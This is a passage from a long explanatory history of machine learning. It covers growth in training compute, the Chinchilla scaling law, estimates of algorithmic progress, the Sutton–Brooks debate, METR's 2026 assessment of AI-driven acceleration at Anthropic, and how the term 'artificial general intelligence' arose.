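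*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much computation was used to train 123 milestone systems published since 1952. Before 2010, this training compute doubled about every 20 months, close to the pace of Moore's law, which suggests that researchers were mostly using faster computers as they arrived. From about 2010, it doubled every six months. Over ten years, the earlier rate multiplies training compute by 64 and the later one by about a million. Starting with AlphaGo, some large companies trained models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as the general trend, and the compute for these models doubled about every ten months.

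The exact rates are uncertain. The pre-2010 rate comes from only 19 systems, and the team picked out the very large models by eye before looking for a rule that would select them. Earlier studies of fewer systems had found a doubling time of 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, and of more than two years between 2018 and 2020. The acceleration itself is much more certain, because it appears whether the later period starts in 2010 or 2012.

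Training compute has kept growing since then. In February 2026, the research group Epoch AI, quoted in Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, estimated that training compute for leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The fastest AI supercomputers grew more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year, according to an April 2025 study that Heffernan also cites. Developers made up part of the difference by lengthening training runs by about half each year. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Epoch's Emberson estimates that the total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

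Faster chips explain only a minority of this growth. For models trained since 2018, chip speed rose about 1.4 times each year, while the number of chips per cluster rose 1.7 times. Developers could afford the larger clusters only because companies were willing to spend far more money. A typical AI data centre now has the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, a GPU that Nvidia released in 2022, according to Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* One H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, as many operations as Roadrunner, the fastest supercomputer of 2008, could do. AI developers therefore had some of the world's largest computers, as the first AI laboratories had.

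### GPT-3

A language model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Nobody has to label the examples, because the text already contains the right answer, so training sets could grow far beyond ImageNet. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which it announced in 2020, on 300 billion tokens.

In most language models each parameter acts as one connection for every token, so the rule of six operations gives:

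training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training GPT-3 took about 6 × 174.6 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 770,000 times as much as AlexNet needed eight years earlier. AlexNet's two graphics cards, working at the rate they did then, would have needed more than 11,000 years to train GPT-3.

The table also includes three other language models. Construction Physics gives the estimates for GPT-2 and GPT-4, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives the figure for PaLM, a Google model.

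| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 1 |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2.3 × 10²¹ | 5,600 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 770,000 |
| PaLM | 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 6 million |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 50 million |

Before GPT-3, researchers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which meant training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, pointed out that a person can usually do a new language task after a sentence of instructions or a couple of examples. GPT-2 had shown some ability to do tasks without fine-tuning, but it did poorly, answering only 4% of one set of factual questions correctly.

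OpenAI's researchers suspected that larger language models would be better at learning tasks from the text they were given. To test this, they trained eight models of the same general design, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and described each task in the model's input, often with 10 to 100 worked examples. The models' connection strengths stayed fixed during the tasks, so they could learn from the examples only by reading them. Larger models did better, and on many tasks they also gained more from the examples. On a set of trivia questions, the largest model, GPT-3, got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last score matched or beat those of the best fine-tuned systems.

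GPT-3 could also do three-digit arithmetic, unscramble words and use a made-up word correctly in a sentence. People had trouble telling its short news articles from those written by journalists. It still did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its training data covered so much of the web that it included some of the test questions. The researchers checked for this overlap and found that it made little difference to most scores.

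GPT-3 was a bigger surprise than AlphaGo for people interested in general intelligence. It did dozens of tasks that nobody had specifically trained it to do, and it differed from GPT-2 mainly in being about a hundred times larger. In October 2021, more than a year after GPT-3 appeared, IEEE Spectrum still wrote that deep-learning systems served narrow purposes and could not carry their abilities from one task to another.

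Computing power alone was not enough to produce this breadth. One analysis that Sevilla and colleagues cite found that GPT-3 took only about 1.5 times as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of 2017. AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go superbly by training on games of Go, while GPT-3 was trained to predict text on nearly every subject, which is easier with a little knowledge of each.

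### The scaling law

OpenAI had some reason to expect that a larger model would do better. Researchers had found that a language model's loss falls smoothly as its size, its data and its training compute grow, and they had begun to fit formulas to the pattern. The best-known formula comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), a DeepMind paper that people usually call "Chinchilla" after the model it introduced:

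L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss on new text. A model's loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and L is the average over many tokens.
- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the error that would remain however large the model and its dataset became, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
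- A and α set how much error comes from the model's limited size, and how fast it shrinks as N grows.
- B and β do the same for the limited amount of data.

DeepMind's team estimated the five constants from the results of many training runs, and got some of them wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, fitted the formula again to 240 of the runs and found α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, instead of 0.339 and 0.285. With the original constants, a developer with more compute should expand the dataset faster than the model. With the higher β, the two should grow at nearly the same rate, so 100 times as much compute calls for about ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens.

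*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) repeats the fit and gives its five constants: E = 1.817, A = 478, B = 2,144, α = 0.347 and β = 0.367. Applying the formula to three models shows what they lacked. Gopher was DeepMind's largest model before Chinchilla, and the two used almost the same training compute.

| Model | Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Error from limited size | Error from limited data | Predicted loss |
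|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.060 | 0.131 | 2.008 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 325 billion | 0.051 | 0.127 | 1.995 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 0.082 | 0.076 | 1.975 |

The comparison between the columns is useful, although these predicted losses are not the ones OpenAI or DeepMind measured, since each company tested on different text. GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on far too little data for their size. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but a lower predicted loss. According to one method in the 2022 paper, a model as large as GPT-3 should have been trained on 4.3 trillion tokens, about 14 times as many as GPT-3 was.

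Under the formula, when model size and data are best balanced, the avoidable part of the loss (everything above E) is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.178. Ten times as much compute removes about a third of the avoidable loss, and halving it takes about 50 times as much. Returns diminish, but the loss keeps falling throughout the range that anyone has measured. A company could therefore predict roughly what a larger model's loss would be before training it. Programs that faced Lighthill's combinatorial explosion had gained far less from faster computers.

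The law summarizes measurements, and other formulas may fit them better. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* finds that it fits DeepMind's own data less well than more flexible statistical methods do. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula that predicts the loss of bigger models with about a third of the error on one large set of training runs. But the law's practical advice seems robust. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the main results hold under three ways of counting a model's parameters.

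A more serious limitation is that the scaling law predicts a model's loss but not which new things the model will be able to do at that loss. Loss tracks performance on many tasks well, as Brown and colleagues noted, but a small drop in average loss may come from slightly better spelling or from learning to multiply. So the scaling law gave developers good grounds for expecting larger models to be better, but much weaker grounds for expecting them to reach human level.

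### Spending compute on answers

The law shows how to get the lowest loss from a given training budget, but a company with millions of users also has to pay for every answer. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, so the company can save money by training a smaller model for much longer than the law's optimum. *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists the training compute of several recent open models. One of them, Qwen3-1.7B, has about a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, but its developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which took slightly more compute than training GPT-3 did.

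This habit uses up text quickly. The largest models need even more, and DeepMind's 2022 paper projected that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 292 trillion tokens, eight times as many as Qwen3 had. The shortage is one of the main themes of the November 2026 report from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), the third in the series. Its panel of 12 credits scaling with the chief advances of the past five years. But Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, writes that limits on data and compute are now constraining scaling, and that the most advanced work is moving towards reasoning and computation at the time of answering. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, adds that new high-quality data is running short, that compute for the leading models costs too much, and that the panel expects smarter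 algorithms and smaller models to matter more.

Reinforcement learning, the method used to train AlphaGo, is one way around the shortage of text. A game of Go ends in a win or a loss, and many problems in mathematics and programming also have answers that a computer can check. In a common version, the model writes several answers to the same problem, each with step-by-step reasoning. A checker marks each answer right or wrong, and training then adjusts the model's connections to make the kind of reasoning that led to right answers more likely. The model writes its own training text, so developers need problems instead of more books and web pages.

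Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts the operations for each token the model writes. Writing the token takes about two operations per parameter. Running it through a reference copy of the model, which helps to stop the new version from drifting too far, takes another two, and learning from it takes six. If a model with 10 billion parameters writes 16 answers of 5,000 tokens each to a single problem, the total is 8 × 10¹⁵ operations, and the only feedback is whether each answer was right or wrong. About 50 such problems would take as much computation as training AlexNet.

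Models that have learned to reason at length can also use more computation on a hard question than on an easy one. The first well-known language model of this kind was OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. An answer of 100 tokens from a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 2 × 10¹³ operations, and one that follows 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 500 times as many. The extra tokens let the model break a problem into steps, check its work and abandon a bad approach. Deep Blue and AlphaGo also did a great deal of computation for each move, but each could search only the moves of one game.

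Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, thinks this change has probably sped up the general progress of AI. He also says that some models improve with extra computation only up to the largest amount they used on a task in training, while newer ones keep improving well beyond it. If he is right, a developer who pays for more computation on one problem can get results from the newer kind that no amount of testing at ordinary cost would reveal.

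Reinforcement learning gives developers another reason to keep models small, since the models have to generate so many answers in training. *Reiner Pope*, a Dwarkesh Podcast lecture by the head of the chip company MatX, estimates that models may now be trained about 100 times beyond the point the Chinchilla law recommends.

Of the AI100 panel's two limits, the one on data looks firmer than the one on compute, because people write new text much more slowly than training sets have grown. The limit on compute is about cost, and so far companies have kept paying. Emberson estimates that the world's stock of AI chips is still doubling every seven months. Companies have changed how they use the chips, however, and by Heffernan's account about two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026 goes to running models and the rest to training them.

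## How much of the revival was due to computing power?

Training compute grew about a millionfold in the ten years after 2010, and AI systems became far more capable. In those years researchers also invented better methods, collected much larger datasets and received much more money. Because these changes happened together, the correlation between computing power and capability doesn't show how much of the improvement computing power caused.

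Researchers in some branches of computer science have run experiments to separate the effects of better hardware from those of better methods. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes one on SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical statement true. In 2020 Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran 2019 solvers on 1999 computers, and solvers from the early 2000s on 2019 computers. Both combinations solved about the same number of problems, so better programs had helped about as much as better hardware.

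Training the largest neural networks on the hardware of 2012 would take far too long, so researchers instead estimate how much less compute a newer method needs to match an older one's score. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that newer image-recognition networks could match AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest, with 44 times less training compute.

### An eight-month halving time

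Ho and colleagues estimated the same kind of saving for language models. They started from the scaling law, which predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D. They assumed that better methods make a model behave as if both numbers were larger:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the model's release year, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the rates at which methods improve. If a 2022 model has a lower loss than a 2018 model with the same N and D, the difference is attributed to better methods in the formula. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, a and b add up to a single rate for compute.

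The team fitted about 90 versions of this formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and chose one that predicted held-out results well. In that version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Over eleven years, halving every eight months reduces the compute needed by a factor of tens of thousands. Because the reductions compound, the two ends of the interval give very different totals, about 700-fold at 14 months and about 90 million-fold at 5 months.

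Ho and colleagues concluded that growth in compute had contributed more to progress than better methods had. Training compute was doubling about every six months, so in two years it doubled four times, while better methods contributed the equivalent of three doublings. By this rough calculation, compute accounted for about 57% of the combined gain. An earlier study of image recognition by Erdil and Besiroglu did not establish which contributed more. It attributed 25–70% of the improvement to methods, 30–55% to compute and 10–30% to data.

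In these estimates, "methods" covers any improvement that the size of the model and its dataset cannot explain, including gains from cleaner or better-chosen text. The estimates apply only to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and leave out later improvements such as reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning.

### Methods that need scale

A bigger problem is that the formula assumes a better method saves the same proportion of compute for small and large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested this assumption and found it was wrong.

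Gundlach and colleagues compared language models of different designs. Before 2017 the usual choice was the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. That year Google researchers introduced the Transformer, which can compare all the tokens in a passage at once, and nearly all large language models since have used it. In small models, trained with around 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested together reduced the computing power needed by a factor of only 7.9 compared with an LSTM. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain from better methods may have been only 20-fold, less than the gain from better hardware.

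The savings were far greater at the scale of the leading models of 2023. On a logarithmic scale, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounted for 72% of the measured savings. Most of the rest came from training smaller models on more text, as DeepMind's Chinchilla paper recommended. The switch to Transformers helped little without a lot of compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes it as a change in the scaling law's exponent, so its advantage grows with compute.

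This makes it impossible to divide the credit cleanly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme case as a formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithm, which helps only as long as there is enough compute to exploit it. With some made-up numbers, the formula gives:

| | Old algorithm (A = 10) | New algorithm (A = 1,000) |
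|---|---|---|
| Little compute (T = 10) | 100 | 100 |
| Much compute (T = 1,000) | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

If a new algorithm alone achieves nothing, more compute alone multiplies capability by 100, and both together multiply it by 10,000, the credit each receives depends on which is added first. Adding compute first credits each with a factor of 100, while adding the algorithm first gives compute all the credit. Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages over the possible orders. In this example, it would give compute 75% of the credit on a logarithmic scale. That is a reasonable convention, but a different one could give a different percentage for the same events.

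Growth in computing power may also have influenced which algorithms were developed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large scales because compute was growing. If chips had remained scarce, researchers would have had more reason to look for methods that get the most out of small machines, and might have found some. If so, the measured savings from better algorithms are partly an effect of computing power. Nobody knows how fast methods would have improved without it.

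### Data and money

Faster computers would have been little use without data. AlexNet depended on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs that existed only because someone had thought it worth making. Language models depended on an even larger collection, the text that people had put on the web for other purposes. The variety of that text is the main reason GPT-3 could do so many kinds of task.

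Better training methods could make up for some shortages of computing power. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a digit-reading network from 1989 with modern training techniques and, as Ho and colleagues report, cut its errors by 60% without making it larger, though it could still only read digits.

Money mattered mainly because it paid for compute. Developers increased training compute faster than before 2010 largely by using many more chips for longer. Investment was also partly a result of the revival, because AlexNet's success attracted companies that could afford thousands of chips. The scaling law later gave those companies some reason to expect bigger models to perform better.

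### The Bitter Lesson

In March 2019 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published a short essay called *The Bitter Lesson*, which became the best-known statement of the case for compute. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers who want a program to do a task usually start by building in what people know about it.
2. This helps in the short term, and the researchers find it satisfying.
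3. The gains eventually level off, and the built-in knowledge can get in the way of further progress.
4. Meanwhile computation keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can make use of more of it win in the end, by a large margin.

The methods he meant were search and learning. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by searching, which dismayed researchers who wanted chess programs to think about the game as people do. Statistical methods beat hand-written linguistic rules in speech recognition, and methods built on human knowledge also lost in computer vision and Go. The lesson was bitter because the researchers whose methods lost had often spent their careers building human knowledge into programs, and that knowledge turned out not to matter.

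Sutton's essay was about which methods to choose, so it is compatible with methods being very important, although people sometimes reduce it to the slogan that compute is all you need. He recommended methods whose advantage grows with compute, and the Transformer is one. Gundlach and colleagues' results therefore support him, even though they show that a single human idea accounts for most of the measured progress.

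Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who had complained in 1991 about the retreat into subproblems, replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that image-recognition networks like AlexNet contained human knowledge. Their designers had built in the fact that an object is the same object wherever it appears in a picture, and a network that had to learn this would need far more computation. In his view, human ingenuity had moved from writing rules to designing networks and choosing data. He also objected that networks need vastly more examples than people do, that chips were improving more slowly than before, and that the brain runs on about 20 watts.

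In 2020, Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google put the point about images to a good test in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*. They trained a Transformer with very little built-in knowledge of how images work. It did somewhat worse than the older kind of network when trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, but better when trained on 300 million. The results support both Brooks's claim that built-in knowledge saves a lot of learning and Sutton's claim that one can eventually do without it.

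Brooks's observation about data is also still correct, since a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words a language model needs. His warning about chips mattered less than he expected. Individual chips improved more slowly than total compute grew, but companies bought more of them and paid for the electricity.

### Has scaling faded?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of deep learning, argued in his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that scaling might already be approaching diminishing returns. He wrote that scaling laws are observations that could stop holding, and that they measure how well a model predicts words, not how well it comprehends them. He expected larger networks to keep making things up and reasoning unreliably, and thought researchers would have to combine them with symbolic AI.

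Marcus's forecast about capability turned out badly. GPT-4 appeared a year later and was much better than its predecessors at almost everything. But his doubts about training ever larger models on ever more text were better founded. In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three creators and a longtime champion of scaling, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up this first stage of training had plateaued.

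Progress sped up anyway. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years to about the end of 2025 as in the two years before. Epoch's best estimate is that the change came in April 2024. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, puts the doubling time for more recent models at about three and a half months.

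The speed-up coincided with the arrival of models that reason at length before answering, but a new method may not be the only cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* points out that, within a few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, models wrote out their reasoning, and they used more compute on each answer. One of the four measures that Epoch examined showed no acceleration. That measure tests models on unusual programming problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers had been training for. The faster progress may therefore have been concentrated in the kinds of task to which developers applied their new compute.

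Marcus has also criticized the evidence. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, he praises the care with which METR assembled its software tasks but objects to ranking them by how long people take, and to the claims that others built on the graph. His objections are a fair warning against generalizing from programming to all mental work. But they don't vindicate the prediction of a wall, because models went on to complete much longer programming tasks. He can claim more credit on symbolic AI. Recent models combine learned and symbolic methods when they write and run programs and check their mathematics with formal proof software, though the neural network does most of what people once tried to do with rules.

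### AI as a cause of its own progress

By 2026, AI itself was another possible cause of progress. Anthropic was using its Claude models to write code and help with its research.

One of those models, Claude Mythos, had scored so well earlier in the year that outsiders looked for an explanation. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought Anthropic might have made an unusually large one-off increase in training compute, which would bring future progress forward without speeding up later progress. *Over eight months of progress in two*, another forum post, also suspected extra compute, though Anthropic credited research by its staff. The post's author guessed that Mythos took about 10²⁷ FLOP to train, some 50 times as much as GPT-4, but noted that this was roughly in line with the industry's long-term trend.

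METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal records of training compute, staffing and test scores. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

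The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. One explanation for the lower figure is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated how good its models were, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that without the unreleased models, one could still argue for a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace.

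METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that by October AI assistance accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI), METR thought that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

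The guess of 80% is the weakest part of the case. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. If progress only doubled, either they were exaggerating or most of the time they saved was on work that had not been holding research back. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a firmer number, an eightfold rise in the code each engineer contributes per day, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

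METR had better evidence than this, but the public cannot see it. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That may be a good reason, but outsiders still have to rely on METR's judgement. That judgement deserves some weight, because METR took no payment from Anthropic and was free to publish its main conclusions. However, METR's team disagreed among themselves and warned that they might be underestimating causes other than AI.

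Even if METR's central guesses are right, compute may still have mattered a lot at Anthropic. On those guesses, the new rate of progress was 1.9 times the old one, and AI assistance accounted for 80% of the extra 0.9. That is about 0.7, or less than two-fifths of the total. More than half of the progress would still come from whatever had produced the old rate, including the steady growth of training compute. AI assistants also run on chips, so a company that replaces some of its researchers' work with AI is using compute in a new way, which METR's finding about training compute doesn't cover.

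### What compute was needed for

Neural networks could not have become generally useful without more computing power. Ho and colleagues estimated how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed to train a language model. If that rate has held since 2020, training a model as good as GPT-3 now takes about 500 times less compute than it did then, but the two graphics cards used to train AlexNet would still need more than twenty years to do it. No known improvement in methods would have made it possible to train such a model on the machines AI researchers had in the 1990s.

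More computing power was not sufficient for the revival, because faster computers help little without suitable programs to run. Expert systems would not have learned common sense on better hardware, and an LSTM would have wasted much of the compute that a Transformer can use. Similar amounts of compute produced both a superb Go player and a model that could attempt almost any task in words, so compute did not determine what a system could do. Faster chips made general systems feasible, but people also had to want to build one and find something general for it to learn from.

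## How did the aim come to be called artificial general intelligence?

The term "artificial general intelligence" is older than the revival that made general systems feasible. A small group of researchers adopted it in the early 2000s, when the goal was still unfashionable. The phrase had already appeared in a 1997 paper about war.

Gubrud (1997), of the University of Maryland, used the term "advanced artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, written for a conference on molecular manufacturing. He meant AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can do almost any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind, such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. He worried that countries with fully automated arms factories would fall into an arms race too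 fast to control, because people had always limited the pace of weapons production by getting tired, making mistakes and resisting being herded into senseless wars.

Gubrud added that such systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could do the work. He also doubted that machines would stop at the human level. A machine that only reproduced human intelligence would never need a break, and its owners could copy it instead of educating each new one for 20 years. The phrase did not catch on, and the people who later made it popular had not heard of his paper.

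### A name for an unfashionable goal

Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about attempts to build AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that their working title was "Real AI". He knew this would be controversial, since narrow AI is also real, so he emailed friends for other ideas. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love the name, but he liked the other suggestions less. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* dates the book to 2007, but Goertzel remembers it as 2005.

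Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same idea. Goertzel and Pennachin avoided that term partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed rude to the people who had built the chess computer Deep Blue. Philosophers also used "strong AI" for the claim, which Searle attacked, that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind. "General intelligence" recalled the g factor, which psychologists infer because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Goertzel admitted that "general" was a problem too, because every real system is better at some things than at others.

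Goertzel told Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that in the 1990s people thought you were "a nutcase" if you even talked about building real thinking machines. In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he said he took his doctorate in mathematics partly because computer science departments were interested in narrow AI. In 2006 he and Bruce Klein, a futurist who wanted AGI to solve the biology of ageing, held a free workshop in Bethesda, Maryland. Goertzel says he realised there that many AI researchers were interested in AGI, and sometimes had projects under way, but kept quiet to protect their reputations. The first full AGI conference was held at the University of Memphis in 2008, and the series became annual.

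This is one man's recollection, and he says he was also hoping to attract money and collaborators for his own projects. The researchers he met had chosen to attend a workshop on AGI. His account fits other evidence that people in the field avoided ambitious labels, but the AI@50 poll, held the same year, suggests that few of these secret enthusiasts expected quick success.

Goertzel wanted the conferences to be open to every approach, whereas earlier discussions of human-level AI had usually tied the goal to a favourite method, such as McCarthy's logic. The name therefore did not commit anyone to symbolic AI or to neural networks, and it could stay in use when most of the field switched from one to the other.

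By 2012 the goal was respectable enough for AAAI's *AI Magazine* to publish *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012). The paper presented a roadmap that had grown out of a 2009 workshop in Tennessee. Adams and colleagues described their aim as that of AI's founders, which the field had largely given up in favour of narrow systems. One such system, IBM's Watson, had beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 but got wrong a question about Chicago's airports that any frequent flyer could have answered. Moving Watson to another field, such as insurance, would have required a lot of reprogramming, which Adams and colleagues compared to performing brain surgery on a person for every new sort of task.

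The group had trouble drawing the roadmap because they lacked a clear starting point and an agreed description of the destination. They settled on a child's development from birth to adulthood, with seven test scenarios as milestones. Language models later developed in a very different order. GPT-3, for example, could write a passable news article but could not pick up a toy. The roadmap article appeared in spring 2012, some months before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, so the term, the conferences and the roadmap all came before deep learning changed researchers' minds.

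### DeepMind and OpenAI

In 2010 Legg founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, intending from the start to build AGI. They planned to solve intelligence first and then use it to solve everything else. The goal was still awkward to state in public. An article carried by SPE, the Society of Petroleum Engineers, describes a talk Hassabis gave in San Francisco that August, in which he began to say he would discuss approaches to building something, stalled, and then said "AGI". Google bought the company in 2014, two years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

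OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its founders, who included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever, said they wanted to advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity, without the need to make money. They used the term "human-level AI" rather than AGI. In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI made AGI its official mission and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It also promised that if another project that cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it.

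Both companies therefore chose the goal before anyone had a system that looked general. DeepMind was founded two years before AlexNet, and OpenAI published its charter two years before GPT-3. Computing power later made the ambition much more believable and attracted far more money to it, but did not create it.

### From imitating a mind to doing many things

In *Claims and Challenges in Evaluating Human-Level Intelligent Systems* (2009), Laird, Wray and colleagues reported that no major project aiming at human-level AI used the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person. They complained that the test was imprecise and hard to repeat, that it covered only some of the abilities people associate with intelligence, and that it offered no intermediate steps by which a weak system could show improvement.

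Imitating people was still a sensible goal for some purposes. Psychologists who build computer models of human thought want a program to take as long as people do to solve a problem and to make the same mistakes. Laird and colleagues wanted a machine to have the full range of human abilities, whether or not it used them the way people do. A system that knew chess, for instance, should be able to play it, teach it, comment on a game and invent variants. It didn't have to play perfectly. Deep Blue played better than anyone, but it couldn't do the other three.

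Judging machines by their performance avoids Searle's objection and the confusion about consciousness that probably affected the poll at AI@50. The idea was not entirely new, since Simon's forecast in the 1960s was already about the work machines could do. But the AGI researchers made performance the only requirement, so a machine did not have to be like a person in any other way.

Breadth is harder to test than imitation. A test of imitation has a clear result when the machine fools the judge, but calling a machine "general" requires first deciding which tasks count, how many it must do and how well. The main definitions of AGI differ on all three.

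### Counting jobs

In 2005, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which would measure progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines could do acceptably. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reprints his description. His examples were 22 job titles from an American employment service, including paralegal, geographer, dishwasher, roofer's helper, and marriage and family counsellor. He expected colleagues to protest that this was far too difficult. Since people do all of those things, he replied, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" Nilsson's lecture slides from 2008 present both tests as ways to find out whether a machine is intelligent.

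The employment test is easy to understand and hard to fake. It also measures physical ability. At least eight of Nilsson's 22 jobs are mainly manual, so a machine that could do no physical work would score at most 14 out of 22, or 64%. Someone who thinks of intelligence as purely mental will find this unfair.

The fraction does not measure generality, because a thousand narrow programs could each do one job. Nilsson knew this, and Adams and colleagues, who adopted his goal, quote him as wanting a single kind of system that people could educate for any of thousands of jobs, instead of a special-purpose machine for each. The test also needs a fixed list of jobs, because employers stop hiring people for work that machines have taken over. If those jobs then drop off the list, the score falls even though machines are doing more.

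OpenAI's definition also uses paid work as the standard, but it requires systems to outperform people, whereas Nilsson asked only for acceptable work. The systems must also be highly autonomous, which presumably means that nobody has to supervise them closely. The charter doesn't specify whether "most economically valuable work" means most jobs, most hours or most of the money people earn, or whether it includes manual work. It is also unclear how to count unpaid work such as bringing up one's own children, which is worth a great deal but has no price.

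These gaps became commercially important because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology came to depend partly on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had agreed on a financial threshold, systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. That is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but it is a poor measure of intelligence, because a very profitable narrow product could meet it while a brilliant system that the company gave away would not. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any announcement of AGI.

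### Legg and Hutter's formula

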